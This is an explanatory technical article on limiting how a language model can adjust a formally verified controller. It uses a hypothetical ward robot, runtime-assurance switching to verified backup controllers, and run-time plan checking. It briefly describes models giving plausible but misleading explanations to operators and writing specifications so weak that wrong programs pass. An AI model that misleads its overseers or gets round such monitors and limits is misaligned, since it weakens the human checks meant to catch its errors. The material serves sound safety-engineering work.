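# Bounding how far a language model can move a formally specified controller

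## The verified controller, the language model and the limit between them

A controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors many times a second and uses the readings to set its motors, valves or switches. For some controllers, engineers can state mathematically what the machine must never do and prove that it never will, given certain assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, a neural network trained on text (and often on images) that turns ordinary instructions into answers or plans. To keep the proof and still use ordinary language, engineers can let a language model adjust a verified controller within limits that a separate mechanism enforces. How much trust this arrangement deserves depends on those limits and on what the engineers proved.

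A hospital might use a wheeled robot to carry meals and medicines around a ward. The robot's collision-avoiding controller makes a new decision at least ten times a second. A vision-language model, which takes camera images and text as input, sends requests to the controller. A nurse types that the tray is for room 12 and that the robot should go gently, because people there are just out of surgery. Based on this message and the view down the corridor, the model requests a destination, a lower top speed and more room around people. Software between the model and the controller accepts a top speed from 0.2 to 1 metre per second and up to one extra metre of clearance, and discards anything else. The influence limit is this enforced restriction on what the model can change, by how much, how fast and how often.

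The robot is hypothetical, but systems similar to both its controller and its language model exist. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) used a seven-billion-parameter model to score how strongly a robot should yield to whatever its camera showed, and fed the score into one setting of a collision-avoiding controller. Letting a model influence the controller can be useful because it helps the robot respond differently to obstacles with the same geometry. With the obstacle's position and size held fixed, the robot gave a person 0.405 metres more clearance than it gave a harmless object, while controllers that used only geometry treated the two alike.

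### What a proof about the robot covers

Control engineers describe the robot with a small vocabulary. Its *state* is the list of quantities that matter for what happens next: position, heading, speed, where the obstacles are. An *action* is what the controller sets, here acceleration and steering, and a *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions. The *plant* is the physical thing under control, and the *plant model* is a set of equations for how its state changes. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, use a general form that for a single machine comes down to

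$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u + d$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $f$ the way the state drifts when left alone, $g$ the effect of the action, and $d$ the *disturbance*, meaning every push and modelling error that the controller did not choose. A *specification* is the precise statement of required behaviour.

The robot's controller can use an existing proof. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a property called passive safety, which means that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. A collision can therefore happen only if an obstacle runs into the robot while it is standing still. The proof assumes that the robot accelerates at no more than $A$, can brake at $b$, and decides again within $\varepsilon$ seconds, and that no obstacle moves faster than $V$. Up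 to that speed, an obstacle may move in any way, including chasing the robot.

At each decision the controller may brake. If the robot has stopped, it may stay put. It may accelerate along a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than

$$\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{w^2}{2b} + V\left(\frac{w}{b} + \varepsilon\right), \qquad w = v + A\varepsilon$$

where $v$ is the robot's current speed and $w$ the speed it could reach before it decides again. In those $\varepsilon$ seconds the robot covers up to $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$, and braking from $w$ to a stop takes another $w^2/2b$. The term with $V$ is how far an obstacle can come towards it all the while. Put in 1 m/s for both speeds, 1 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, and a tenth of a second for $\varepsilon$, and the robot needs 1.91 metres.

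The proof uses an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Here the set contains every state in which the robot is stopped or the obstacle is farther away than $v^2/2b + Vv/b$ (1.5 metres at the speeds above). The robot starts at rest, so it starts inside. Each permitted choice keeps it inside until the next decision, and no state in the set has a moving robot touching an obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues checked this argument with a theorem prover and left $A$, $b$, $\varepsilon$ and $V$ as symbols, so one proof covers all their values.

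The theorem covers every behaviour that its assumptions allow, not only those seen in test drives. The robot navigates with the dynamic window algorithm, which narrows the possible motions to those from which the robot can still stop, then picks the one that makes the best progress towards the goal. Mitsch and colleagues left that choice out of the proof. They showed that all the remaining motions are safe, so the theorem holds whether a good planner, a random process or an unreliable language model makes the choice.

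This lets a language model influence the controller without affecting the guarantee, but only within narrow limits. Formal verification cannot show that the plant model is realistic. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the proof is still correct for the modelled robot but no longer applies to the real one. A language model with access to the wrong settings could cause the same problem. For example, if it could set $V$ and set it to zero because the corridor looked empty, the required clearance would fall from 1.91 metres to 0.71. That could be too little if somebody then walked out of a side room.

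### Safety properties and liveness properties

"Never hit anything while moving" is a safety property, and "get the tray to room 12" is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave this distinction its standard form. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. If a run violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch of the run already makes the violation impossible to repair. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite opening stretch. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the tray without a collision" combines never colliding with eventually delivering the tray.

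The difference matters for enforcement because a monitor can detect a safety violation when it occurs, and sometimes a step before, but can never detect a violation of a pure liveness property. A robot that has stood in a corridor for six hours might still set off. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. "Deliver the tray within ten minutes" has failed for good once ten minutes pass without a delivery, so a monitor can detect the failure.

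Safety proofs also differ from liveness proofs. A safety proof shows that an invariant holds, as the robot's did, while a liveness proof must show that some quantity keeps decreasing until the system reaches its goal. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their cautious robot can still reach a goal and pass an intersection, but this shows only that a way to do so exists. Whether the robot takes it depends on what chooses its actions, which on the ward is partly the language model.

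### Why not verify the language model too?

The language model is slow, its outputs vary, and its input is open-ended language. These obstacles are not equally deep.

Slowness is the easiest problem to quantify. If the controller had to wait for the model at every decision, and a reply could take two seconds, the clearance formula with $\varepsilon = 2$ would require 13.5 metres of free space before the robot could speed up from 1 m/s. The theorem would still hold, but the robot would be useless. Chen and Chandra cut their model's average round trip to 0.158 seconds, partly by taking the score from the probabilities of its next output instead of waiting for finished text. That is still longer than the 0.0167 seconds between their controller's actions, and a proof needs the maximum round trip, which they don't report. Their controller keeps using the latest score while the model works on the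 next one.

Variation in a language model's answers is a smaller problem than it seems, because anyone willing to accept slower running can remove it. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always takes its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, which can change the model's choice between nearly tied tokens. With a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical, and in a separate speed test the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The problem persists in ordinary use. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found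 that batching changed 62 of 32,640 token choices in a small model, all of them near-ties. Even without the fix, an unpredictable component need not invalidate a proof, as the robot's obstacles show, so long as something bounds what it can do.

A perfectly repeatable language model would still have no proof behind it. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write the claim that a verifier has to establish as

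$$\forall w \in D:\; R(M(w)) = 1$$

or, for every input $w$ in the domain $D$, the output $M(w)$ of the model meets the requirement $R$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible instructions of twenty tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the task is tractable only where $D$ has a formal description. Ten fixed commands have one. Whatever a nurse might type does not.

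A verifier that works on the network's internals can do better than trying inputs one at a time, because it can check whole regions of inputs at once. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) accepts that networks can be formally verified in principle, and treats scale as the essential test. The field still has far to go on scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The largest network in their competition had 138 million parameters, about a fiftieth of Chen and Chandra's model. The networks in its dedicated vision-transformer benchmark, which were the most similar to a language model, had under 80,000. That benchmark also only required verifying that the label on a small picture stays the same when no pixel value changes by more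 than 1/255.

For the controller, $R$ was a distance greater than zero, but nobody has a formula for "the model understood the nurse". *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that maps images and instructions directly to robot movements, and found it sensitive to paraphrase and to instructions with too little or too much detail. When told to "put the apple away", the arm at first moved about at random. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) recounts a benchmark result in which robot policies succeeded just as often when the instructions were nonsense, because they replayed a memorised movement whatever the words were. A test that counted only successes would not have revealed that the policies were ignoring the instructions.

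Baheri and Wei (2026) point out in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* that even a successful proof about one language model goes out of date when operators replace the model, which happens within months. They attach their guarantee to the interface between the model and its surroundings, so it holds for any model behind the same filter.

The idea of placing a guarantee outside the untrusted component is old. Supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s, computes a supervisor that disables events that would take a system outside its specification. The Simplex architecture of the 1990s switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one while the trusted one can still keep the machine safe. In the 2010s researchers built shields, which block or replace a learned policy's disallowed actions, and Baheri and Wei still describe theirs as a supervisory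 controller. The untrusted component can now be a language model. *When control meets large language models* (2026) finds that the clearest evidence of language models working inside the control loop comes from robotics. Du and Chan describe a "safety chip" that translates a user's constraints into formal logic and blocks actions that would violate them. Across the systems they surveyed, they found that the guarantees weaken as the model is coupled more tightly to the fast control loop.

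### Four things "safe" can mean

Suppose the nurse sends the robot sixty metres down a busy corridor with a tray of medicines. Because the corridor is busy, the language model selects the lowest permitted speed, 0.2 m/s, and the trip takes five minutes instead of one. Near the end, somebody leaves a trolley in the way. The robot stops, as it should, but it is in the doorway of the resuscitation room and stays there. The tray also belongs to another patient, because the model matched the wrong name.

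The robot touched nothing, and its safety property held throughout. But it did not finish the task, it performed poorly even while it was moving, and nobody wanted the outcome. People use "safe" to mean that the safety property holds, that the task gets done, that the robot performs well, or that the outcome is wanted, often in the same conversation. Only the safety property has been proved.

A controller can easily fail to finish its task, because standing still satisfies many safety properties. Baheri and Wei prove that a filter that only lets an agent halt always meets their risk budget, and they call it "safe and useless". Poor performance is a matter of degree. The creeping robot does make progress, but even a proof that it eventually arrives would not rule out a journey of five minutes, or fifty.

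A better specification could prevent the doorway problem, but not the wrong tray. Mitsch and colleagues anticipated the first. They note that a passively safe robot may stop where an obstacle can no longer avoid it, and they proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which leaves others room to brake. For people who move at 1 m/s, react within half a second and slow at 1 m/s², this adds a metre to the clearance. A designer could similarly rule out stopping in marked doorways. The wrong tray can't be ruled out this way because a specification can only mention what the plant model's state contains, and that state consists of positions and speeds, with no entry for whose medicine is on board. It is also unwise to rely on the language model to detect the error, since *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) observes that most planners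 built on language models produce a plan for any command, without separating the hazardous ones from the rest.

Anyone who builds or judges such a robot therefore needs to know which guarantees still hold once a language model can adjust the controller, how to set the limits on those adjustments, and what harm the model can cause within them, whether by mistake or because someone is deliberately steering it. A very tight limit removes the help that justified using the model. On the ward, however, the robot could block a resuscitation room or leave a patient with the wrong medicine without breaking any limit.

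## Choosing what the model may change

Before setting limits, engineers have to decide which part of the system the language model can change. On the ward, it could help design the controller before anyone switches the robot on, or it could steer the wheels itself. The more directly the model controls the wheels, the more it can respond to what happens in the corridor, and the less engineers can check in advance.

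In their September 2026 survey, Du and Chan describe four roles a model can have in a control loop. As an interpreter, it turns instructions or logs into a formal goal or an estimate of the system's state. As a supervisor, it sets values inside the controller, such as targets or modes. As a planner, it breaks a task into steps. As an in-loop policy, it outputs the actions itself.

They also sort systems into three categories by the guarantee that remains. In a *design-time* system, the model works offline and engineers verify the result before it reaches the machine, so the guarantee can be as strong as any in classical control. In a *supervisory* system, the model adjusts a certified controller while the machine runs. The inner loop remains stable, meaning the state stays near its target and returns there after a disturbance. In an *LLM-dominant* system, the model's own plans or actions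 drive the machine, and the guarantees are weak or based only on tests.

For supervisory systems, the guarantee is still mostly a goal. In their survey, Du and Chan found almost no formal stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop, and they call this the field's central open problem. The usual proofs need a bound on every disturbance, and nobody has a general bound on a language model's errors. Du and Chan offer a template for such a proof, but it needs an error bound for each system. The ward robot's safety proof doesn't need one because it holds for any choice among the permitted motions.

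### From offline design to direct control

Offline design preserves the most of the proof. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) had a model propose a controller together with a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. One task was to keep a system with two state variables, starting within 0.6 of the origin, out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the function $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside the unit circle. This left four statements to prove. The controller's commands must stay within the actuators' limits. The function must be non-negative at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing along the system's path wherever it equals zero, so that the system cannot leave the circle.

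Solvers that search for counterexamples proved three of these statements and ran out of time on the fourth, which contained a cosine. On its third attempt, the model proved the fourth in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. The model was allowed to write the proof but not the statement. The method verified 81 of 105 such tasks. The 24 failures used computing time but produced no false guarantees.

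Feedback from the checker helps a lot. In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a model solved 41 of 100 tasks from a single prompt and 90 when it could revise its proposals. However, that checker sometimes replaces functions such as cosine with approximations, in which case the proof holds only for the approximation.

An offline guarantee covers only what was checked. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested model-written programs for the industrial computers that run factory equipment, which read their inputs and update their outputs in repeated scans. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% gave the right outputs after every scan. One program finished with the right outputs after being wrong for two scans in the middle. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the useful rule that any edit cancels all earlier test results.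 But one of its headline measures, "verified pass", requires only 80% of the properties to hold, so a program could pass even if the property about collisions doesn't hold. Even a complete offline proof leaves the system less flexible, since the finished controller can't respond to a nurse's message.

To respond, the model has to work while the robot is in service, and the most distant way to do so is to interpret the goal. It can translate the message into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen eventually (F) or always (G). "Go to room 12 and never stop in a doorway" becomes

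$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{room12} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{stopped in doorway}$$

and a conventional planner looks for a route that satisfies it. The collision proof carries over if the formula adds to the engineers' safety specification and cannot replace any of it. Nothing in that proof shows that the formula is what the nurse meant. As *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) points out, a grammatically valid formula can still have the wrong meaning.

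A statistical guarantee can partly fill this gap. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, translate each formula back into English, compare it with the original instruction, and check whether repeated translations agree. From these signals they compute a suspicion score, and the system declines any translation that scores too high. They set the threshold with $n$ instructions whose correct formulas they know. If $k$ wrong formulas would get through, the threshold is acceptable when

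$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk. With 199 instructions and a risk of 5%, at most nine wrong formulas may pass. The bound is an average and assumes that future instructions resemble the test ones. It also counts errors as a share of all instructions, including the declined ones. If the system declines half of them, a tenth of the goals it accepts could be wrong.

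A person can also help with the translation. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) guarantees a chosen success rate if the system asks the user whenever several translations remain plausible and the user picks the right one when it is listed. In *T3 Planner* (2025), people trained in formal methods check the formulas, but a ward could hardly provide such people for every tray. Translation also reduces flexibility because it can keep only what the logic's vocabulary can express. If the logic has no symbol for "gently", that part of the message is lost.

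"Gently" can still reach the robot as a setting. The model can change a reference (a target such as a speed), a weight (the importance of comfort relative to time) or a mode (such as "crowded corridor"). One of Du and Chan's examples is LanguageMPC, in which a language model's decisions adjust the settings of a car's motion optimiser. The controller's proof still holds if it covers every value the model can set and every change between values.

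Without that condition, plausible settings can be dangerous. *LMI-Net* (2026) tested a neural network, not a language model, that chose feedback gains, the numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts to errors. On systems less stable than those in its training data, a version that was only penalised for breaking the stability condition broke it 79.2% of the time, and 56.7% of its choices made the system unstable. The paper's remedy is to move each output to the nearest point in a certified set. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a language model tuned controllers by reading simulated responses, which are weaker evidence than a certificate because they cover only the conditions that somebody simulated. A model that can change only settings is also limited in what it can contribute, since it can slow the robot down but can't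 suggest going round by the other corridor.

A model can be limited to choosing from a menu of plans. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small harbour vessel. After an alarm, software finds the water in a camera image, generates short straight paths, and drops any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of anything other than water. It numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths, and a vision-language model picks one, or picks 0 to hold position. A human operator can take over at any moment.

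On 40 scenes with hazards such as fires, divers' flags and people in the water, the best of the 2025 models picked a path that human raters found acceptable 68% of the time. Always holding position would have scored 45%. Models were better at describing the scene than at choosing a path. The top score for naming the hazard, its implications and a sensible response was 0.87 out of 1.

A menu's guarantee is only as strong as the check on its items, and here that check is not a proof. Forty pixels can represent many metres far away but very little distance near the hull. A menu also preserves a safety proof only if every item is still safe when the machine starts to carry it out. In the trial on the water, the model took about 30 seconds, and other boats can move in that time. The menu also prevents the model from choosing any plan that the generator did not produce.

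A model that issues actions directly loses almost no flexibility. Du and Chan give the example of RT-2, which turns images and instructions straight into robot motions and has essentially no formal guarantee of its own. A separate filter can restore the safety property. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AEGIS, which changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the robot in a mathematically defined safe set. The filter must check every action before it reaches the motors. Like the collision proof, it also depends on an accurate model of the robot. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) warns that similar methods often take such a model for granted.

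### Rules for the interface

The model's output should have a fixed type and, where possible, a finite set of values. If the ward robot accepts five speeds and three clearances, engineers can check all 15 combinations. Software should reject an out-of-range value instead of replacing it with the nearest permitted one, which would turn a nonsensical request for 50 m/s into full speed. Chen and Chandra rule out malformed answers by computing their score as a weighted average of the digits 0 to 9, divided by ten, so it always lies between 0 and 0.9.

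The effects of free text are harder to bound, even when the controller doesn't use it. On the harbour vessel, only the path number affects the boat's motion, but the operator also sees the model's short explanation. Christensen and colleagues found that models sometimes recommended caution that sounded sensible without having identified the hazard. Such an explanation could mislead the operator, who is meant to catch the model's mistakes.

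The model's influence can be one-sided or two-sided. Chen and Chandra make it one-sided. Distance and speed set a cap on how aggressively the robot may approach an obstacle, and the model can only make the robot more cautious than that, so a wrong answer cannot loosen the cap. Two-sided influence also lets the model relax the normal setting, so the proof has to hold at the most permissive value the model can reach. On the ward, the influence is one-sided if the normal speed is 1 m/s and the model can only lower it, but two-sided if the normal speed is 0.6 m/s and the model can raise it to 1 m/s, even though the range of speeds may be the same.

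One-sided influence is easier to defend, but the outcome can still be worse than without the model. In Chen and Chandra's simulations, the controller that used the cap alone hit people who crossed its path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, so the cap itself didn't guarantee safety. Another adaptive controller was more cautious, keeping much farther from a person, but still hit them when they moved unexpectedly. A robot that may only slow down also can't hurry out of the way of a resuscitation team.

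The update rate needs a limit as well. Chen and Chandra's system queries its model 12 times a second, while the harbour vessel's system does so only once per alarm. Frequent updates keep the information current, but rapid switching between modes can destabilise a machine even if each mode is stable alone. Du and Chan note that the stability of such model-triggered switches is still largely unanalysed. Unless a proof covers switching, the interface should enforce a minimum time between changes.

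The model's outputs should also expire. In Du and Chan's general model, a failed call leaves the last value in place, which could keep a robot at its "empty corridor" setting long after the corridor has filled. Chen and Chandra discard a score after 1.8 seconds, in which their robot can travel 0.9 metres. But they count from when the answer arrives, so an answer that took five seconds would be treated as new even though it describes an image five seconds old. Counting from when the camera took the image would be safer. The right lifetime also depends on the source of the information. A judgement about the corridor is out of date within seconds, while the nurse's request to go gently should last for the whole trip.

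The controller needs a default for when the model's output expires or never arrives. Chen and Chandra's robot falls back to the cap alone. Since the model could only add caution, losing its output can only make the robot less cautious, and when the connection drops, the robot may pass closer to someone it had been giving extra room. Falling back to the most cautious setting avoids this, but then every outage slows the robot. The harbour vessel holds its position after a timeout or an invalid answer, but raters found holding position acceptable in fewer than half of the scenes. Engineers therefore have to check the default as carefully as any plan the model can choose.

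### When the model writes the constraints

All the options above assume that someone other than the model has written the constraints. When those constraints are fixed, the proof covers even the most harmful sequence of choices they allow. If the model writes the constraints itself, the proof shows only that the robot obeys them, and they may forbid nothing.

In software verification, for example, *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined a model-written specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. The specification covered only lower-case input and required only that the result be some capital letter. The verifier accepted it, and also accepted an empty specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models written requirements along with programs, 903 of which were wrong. Some wrong programs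 passed because the model's specification was too weak, and others because the model had copied the program's error into the specification. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.

In some robot systems, such as RoboGuard, a language model already translates written safety rules into temporal logic. It is safer to keep the engineers' constraints in force and let the model only add to them. On the ward, the model could declare room 7 off limits, but it could not reduce the required clearance. The collision proof still holds after any such addition, provided that braking and standing still are always permitted. Otherwise, two contradictory rules could leave the controller with no permitted action.

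### The choice for the ward robot

The model can act on the nurse's message by setting a destination and a gentler manner of driving, without steering. A reasonable design would combine several of the options but exclude direct control.

| What the model may change | On the ward | What stays proved, and when | Cost in flexibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design, offline | Draft the controller and its proof | Every property that a sound checker proves for the final version | No response to messages or images | Allow before installation |
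| The goal | Pick a room from a fixed list | No collision while moving, if the goal cannot alter the safety specification | No requests outside the list | Allow, with the nurse confirming room and tray |
| Settings | Lower the top speed, add up to 1 m of clearance | The same, if the proof covers every value and every change | Cannot exceed the normal speed | Allow; camera-based settings expire in seconds, the nurse's last for the trip |
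| The plan | Choose another route or a marked waiting bay | The same, if the plan is still safe when the robot starts it | Only plans that the software generates | Allow when the way is blocked; use a checked default if the model is silent |
| Actions | Steer and accelerate | The same, if a filter checks every action | Almost none until the filter intervenes | Do not allow; the task doesn't need it |
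| Constraints | Write rules about clearance or closed rooms | Nothing fixed in advance, unless the rules only add to the engineers' own | Additions can block useful routes | Allow additions only, never on braking or standing still |

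## Switching to a verified backup controller

The ward robot's language model doesn't need to steer, but other tasks may need an unverified controller that sets actions directly. The Simplex architecture allows this by keeping a simpler, verified controller ready to take over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers and install updates on safety-critical systems that were already running.

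The *advanced controller* does the job well but has not been proven safe. The *baseline controller* does less, perhaps only braking, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time. The *decision module* checks the machine's state at regular intervals and puts one of the two in control. A language model can serve as the advanced controller, alone or inside a larger planner. The baseline should work on a different principle, because *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant components can share design faults. A second language model would therefore be a poor backup for the first.

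### The recoverable region

A moving machine cannot stop at once, so the decision module must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. The states from which it can do so form the *recoverable region*. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines this region as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves under the baseline's control. It is therefore an invariant set, like the one in the ward robot's proof.

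If the baseline only brakes, a state is recoverable when the gap to the nearest obstacle exceeds the braking distance, $v^2/2b$. For a robot moving at $v = 2$ m/s that brakes at $b = 2$ m/s², this distance is 1 metre. At that speed, a robot 0.9 metres from a wall is already outside the recoverable region, even though it has not hit anything yet.

The same idea applies to quantities other than distance. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline can only switch off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin the patient has already received. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood glucose will stay above the danger level with the pump off. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) treats battery charge the same way for a drone whose baseline lands it. The baseline takes over while the drone still has enough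 charge to land, even if the advanced controller uses power as fast as it can until then.

### The switching test

The decision module has to consider every command that the advanced controller could send before the next check. Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall at 1.9 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², and the module decides every 0.1 seconds. The worst command is full acceleration. In the next period the robot could travel

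$$1.9 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.195 \text{ metres}$$

and reach 2.0 m/s, from which it needs another $2.0^2/(2 \times 2) = 1.0$ metre to stop. The module must therefore switch to the baseline when the gap is below 1.195 metres. In general, the distance is

$$v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

which is the ward robot's clearance formula for an obstacle that stands still. A longer decision period $\varepsilon$ gives the robot more time to travel and also more time to gain speed:

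| Decision period | Distance before the next decision | Speed by then | Stopping distance | Switch when the gap is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.195 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.000 m | 1.195 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.075 m | 2.4 m/s | 1.440 m | 2.515 m |
| 1 s | 2.400 m | 2.9 m/s | 2.103 m | 4.503 m |
| 2 s | 5.800 m | 3.9 m/s | 3.803 m | 9.603 m |

These distances depend on the decision module's period, so a slow language model does not lengthen them as long as the module can brake without waiting for the model's output.

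### Why switching in time is enough

The machine never leaves the recoverable region, which contains no unsafe states. The proof is by induction. The machine starts inside the region. At each decision, if no permitted command could take it out before the next decision, the advanced controller stays in control and the machine is still inside at the next check. Otherwise, the baseline takes over while the machine is inside, and by definition keeps it there.

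This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands. Desai and colleagues proved a version for any advanced controller whose outputs stay within the set of commands that the switching test considered. The influence limit therefore has to keep commands within that set. If the test assumes acceleration of at most 1 m/s² but the interface allows 3 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds.

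The simple version of the argument also assumes that the baseline acts as soon as the module switches. Desai and colleagues allowed for a delay of up to one period before the baseline acts, so their module checks two periods ahead. For the robot driving towards the wall, this raises the switching distance from 1.195 to 1.503 metres.

Even so, the timing assumption failed in Desai and colleagues' own tests. They simulated a surveillance drone for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres. The baseline controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the module switched correctly but the computer did not run the baseline controller soon enough. They expected a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, to prevent such crashes.

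At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general form of the switching argument in a theorem prover. To use it for a particular machine, engineers have to prove three things:

- The machine starts in a safe state, and either the advanced controller may run or the baseline is able to take over.
- While the advanced controller runs, with checks at most $\tau$ seconds apart, the machine stays safe. If a check then fails, the machine is in a state that the baseline can handle.
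- From any such state, the baseline keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

Only the middle statement involves the advanced controller, and it needs just a bound on what that controller can do. In NASA's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a line. The advanced controller may accelerate in any way up to $A$, and the baseline brakes at $A$. Stopping after full acceleration takes as much distance as speeding up did, so the baseline has to take over by the halfway point. If the line is 8 metres away and $A$ is 2 m/s², the vehicle could be halfway after two seconds, so $\tau$ can be at most two seconds. Slagel and colleagues discovered that they needed this limit while working on the proof. In a follow-up on drones, Slagel, White and colleagues derived how often the sensors must take readings.

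### Handing control back

In the original architecture, the advanced controller stayed disabled until a person enabled it again. This is safe but can be slow. Desai and colleagues timed a drone on one route. It took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, which risked a collision, 24 seconds with the baseline alone, and 14 seconds with switching in both directions. In the 104-hour simulation, advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

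Handing control back as soon as the switching test passes again can make the robot lurch. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.9 m/s with a gap of 1.19 metres, and the baseline brakes. After 0.1 seconds the robot is moving at 1.7 m/s with 1.01 metres left. The switching test requires only 0.985 metres at that speed, so the advanced controller gets control back. If it accelerates, the robot is moving at 1.8 m/s a moment later with 0.835 metres left, and the baseline has to brake again.

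A stricter test for returning control prevents this. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that, at full speed, switches to its baseline controller if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The advanced controller takes over again only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees it at least four more steps in control. They also describe simulating the advanced controller for several steps and returning control if those steps would not trigger another switch to the baseline. This alternative suits a small neural network better than a language model, whose answers are slow to compute and may vary.

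### A switching system in service

The US Air Force has used a related system on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the advanced controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, as Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes. It waits until the last moment because, under the requirements Air Combat Command lists, it should act only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

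Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

This record is good evidence that a late automatic takeover can work outside the laboratory, but it is not proof. A count of saves leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The pilot can also override the system. A language model in the advanced role should not be able to do so, because the safety argument requires the decision module's choice to be final.

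### Checking backup plans at run time

Engineers often cannot verify a baseline controller in advance, especially for machines with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check individual plans while the machine runs instead. At each step the advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline builds a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state where the machine can safely stay forever. For the ward robot, a plan might be to accelerate for one period, brake, and then stand still.

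The decision module simulates the plan or, if there are disturbances, computes all the states the machine could reach. If every state is safe, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed. The machine begins with a safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it. By induction, the machine stays safe even when both controllers are faulty, provided the decision module and its plant model are correct.

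A module could achieve safety by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the module never interferes under three conditions: the advanced controller's commands always leave a way to recover, the baseline always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

In one simulation, twelve robots had to cross to the opposite side of a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The module rejected proposed plans 10 times, all the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In another simulation, groups of F-16s flew towards the same point and had to stay 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart. The baseline used neural networks derived from an existing collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft.

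With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while run-time checks kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe, but the checks kept a separation of at least 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, the minimum separation was 5,342 feet under the networks alone and only 1,600 feet with the checks, because the checked system intervened less and let the aircraft fly more direct routes. But a system that uses almost all of the permitted margin has little left for errors in its plant model.

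### Retraining the advanced controller

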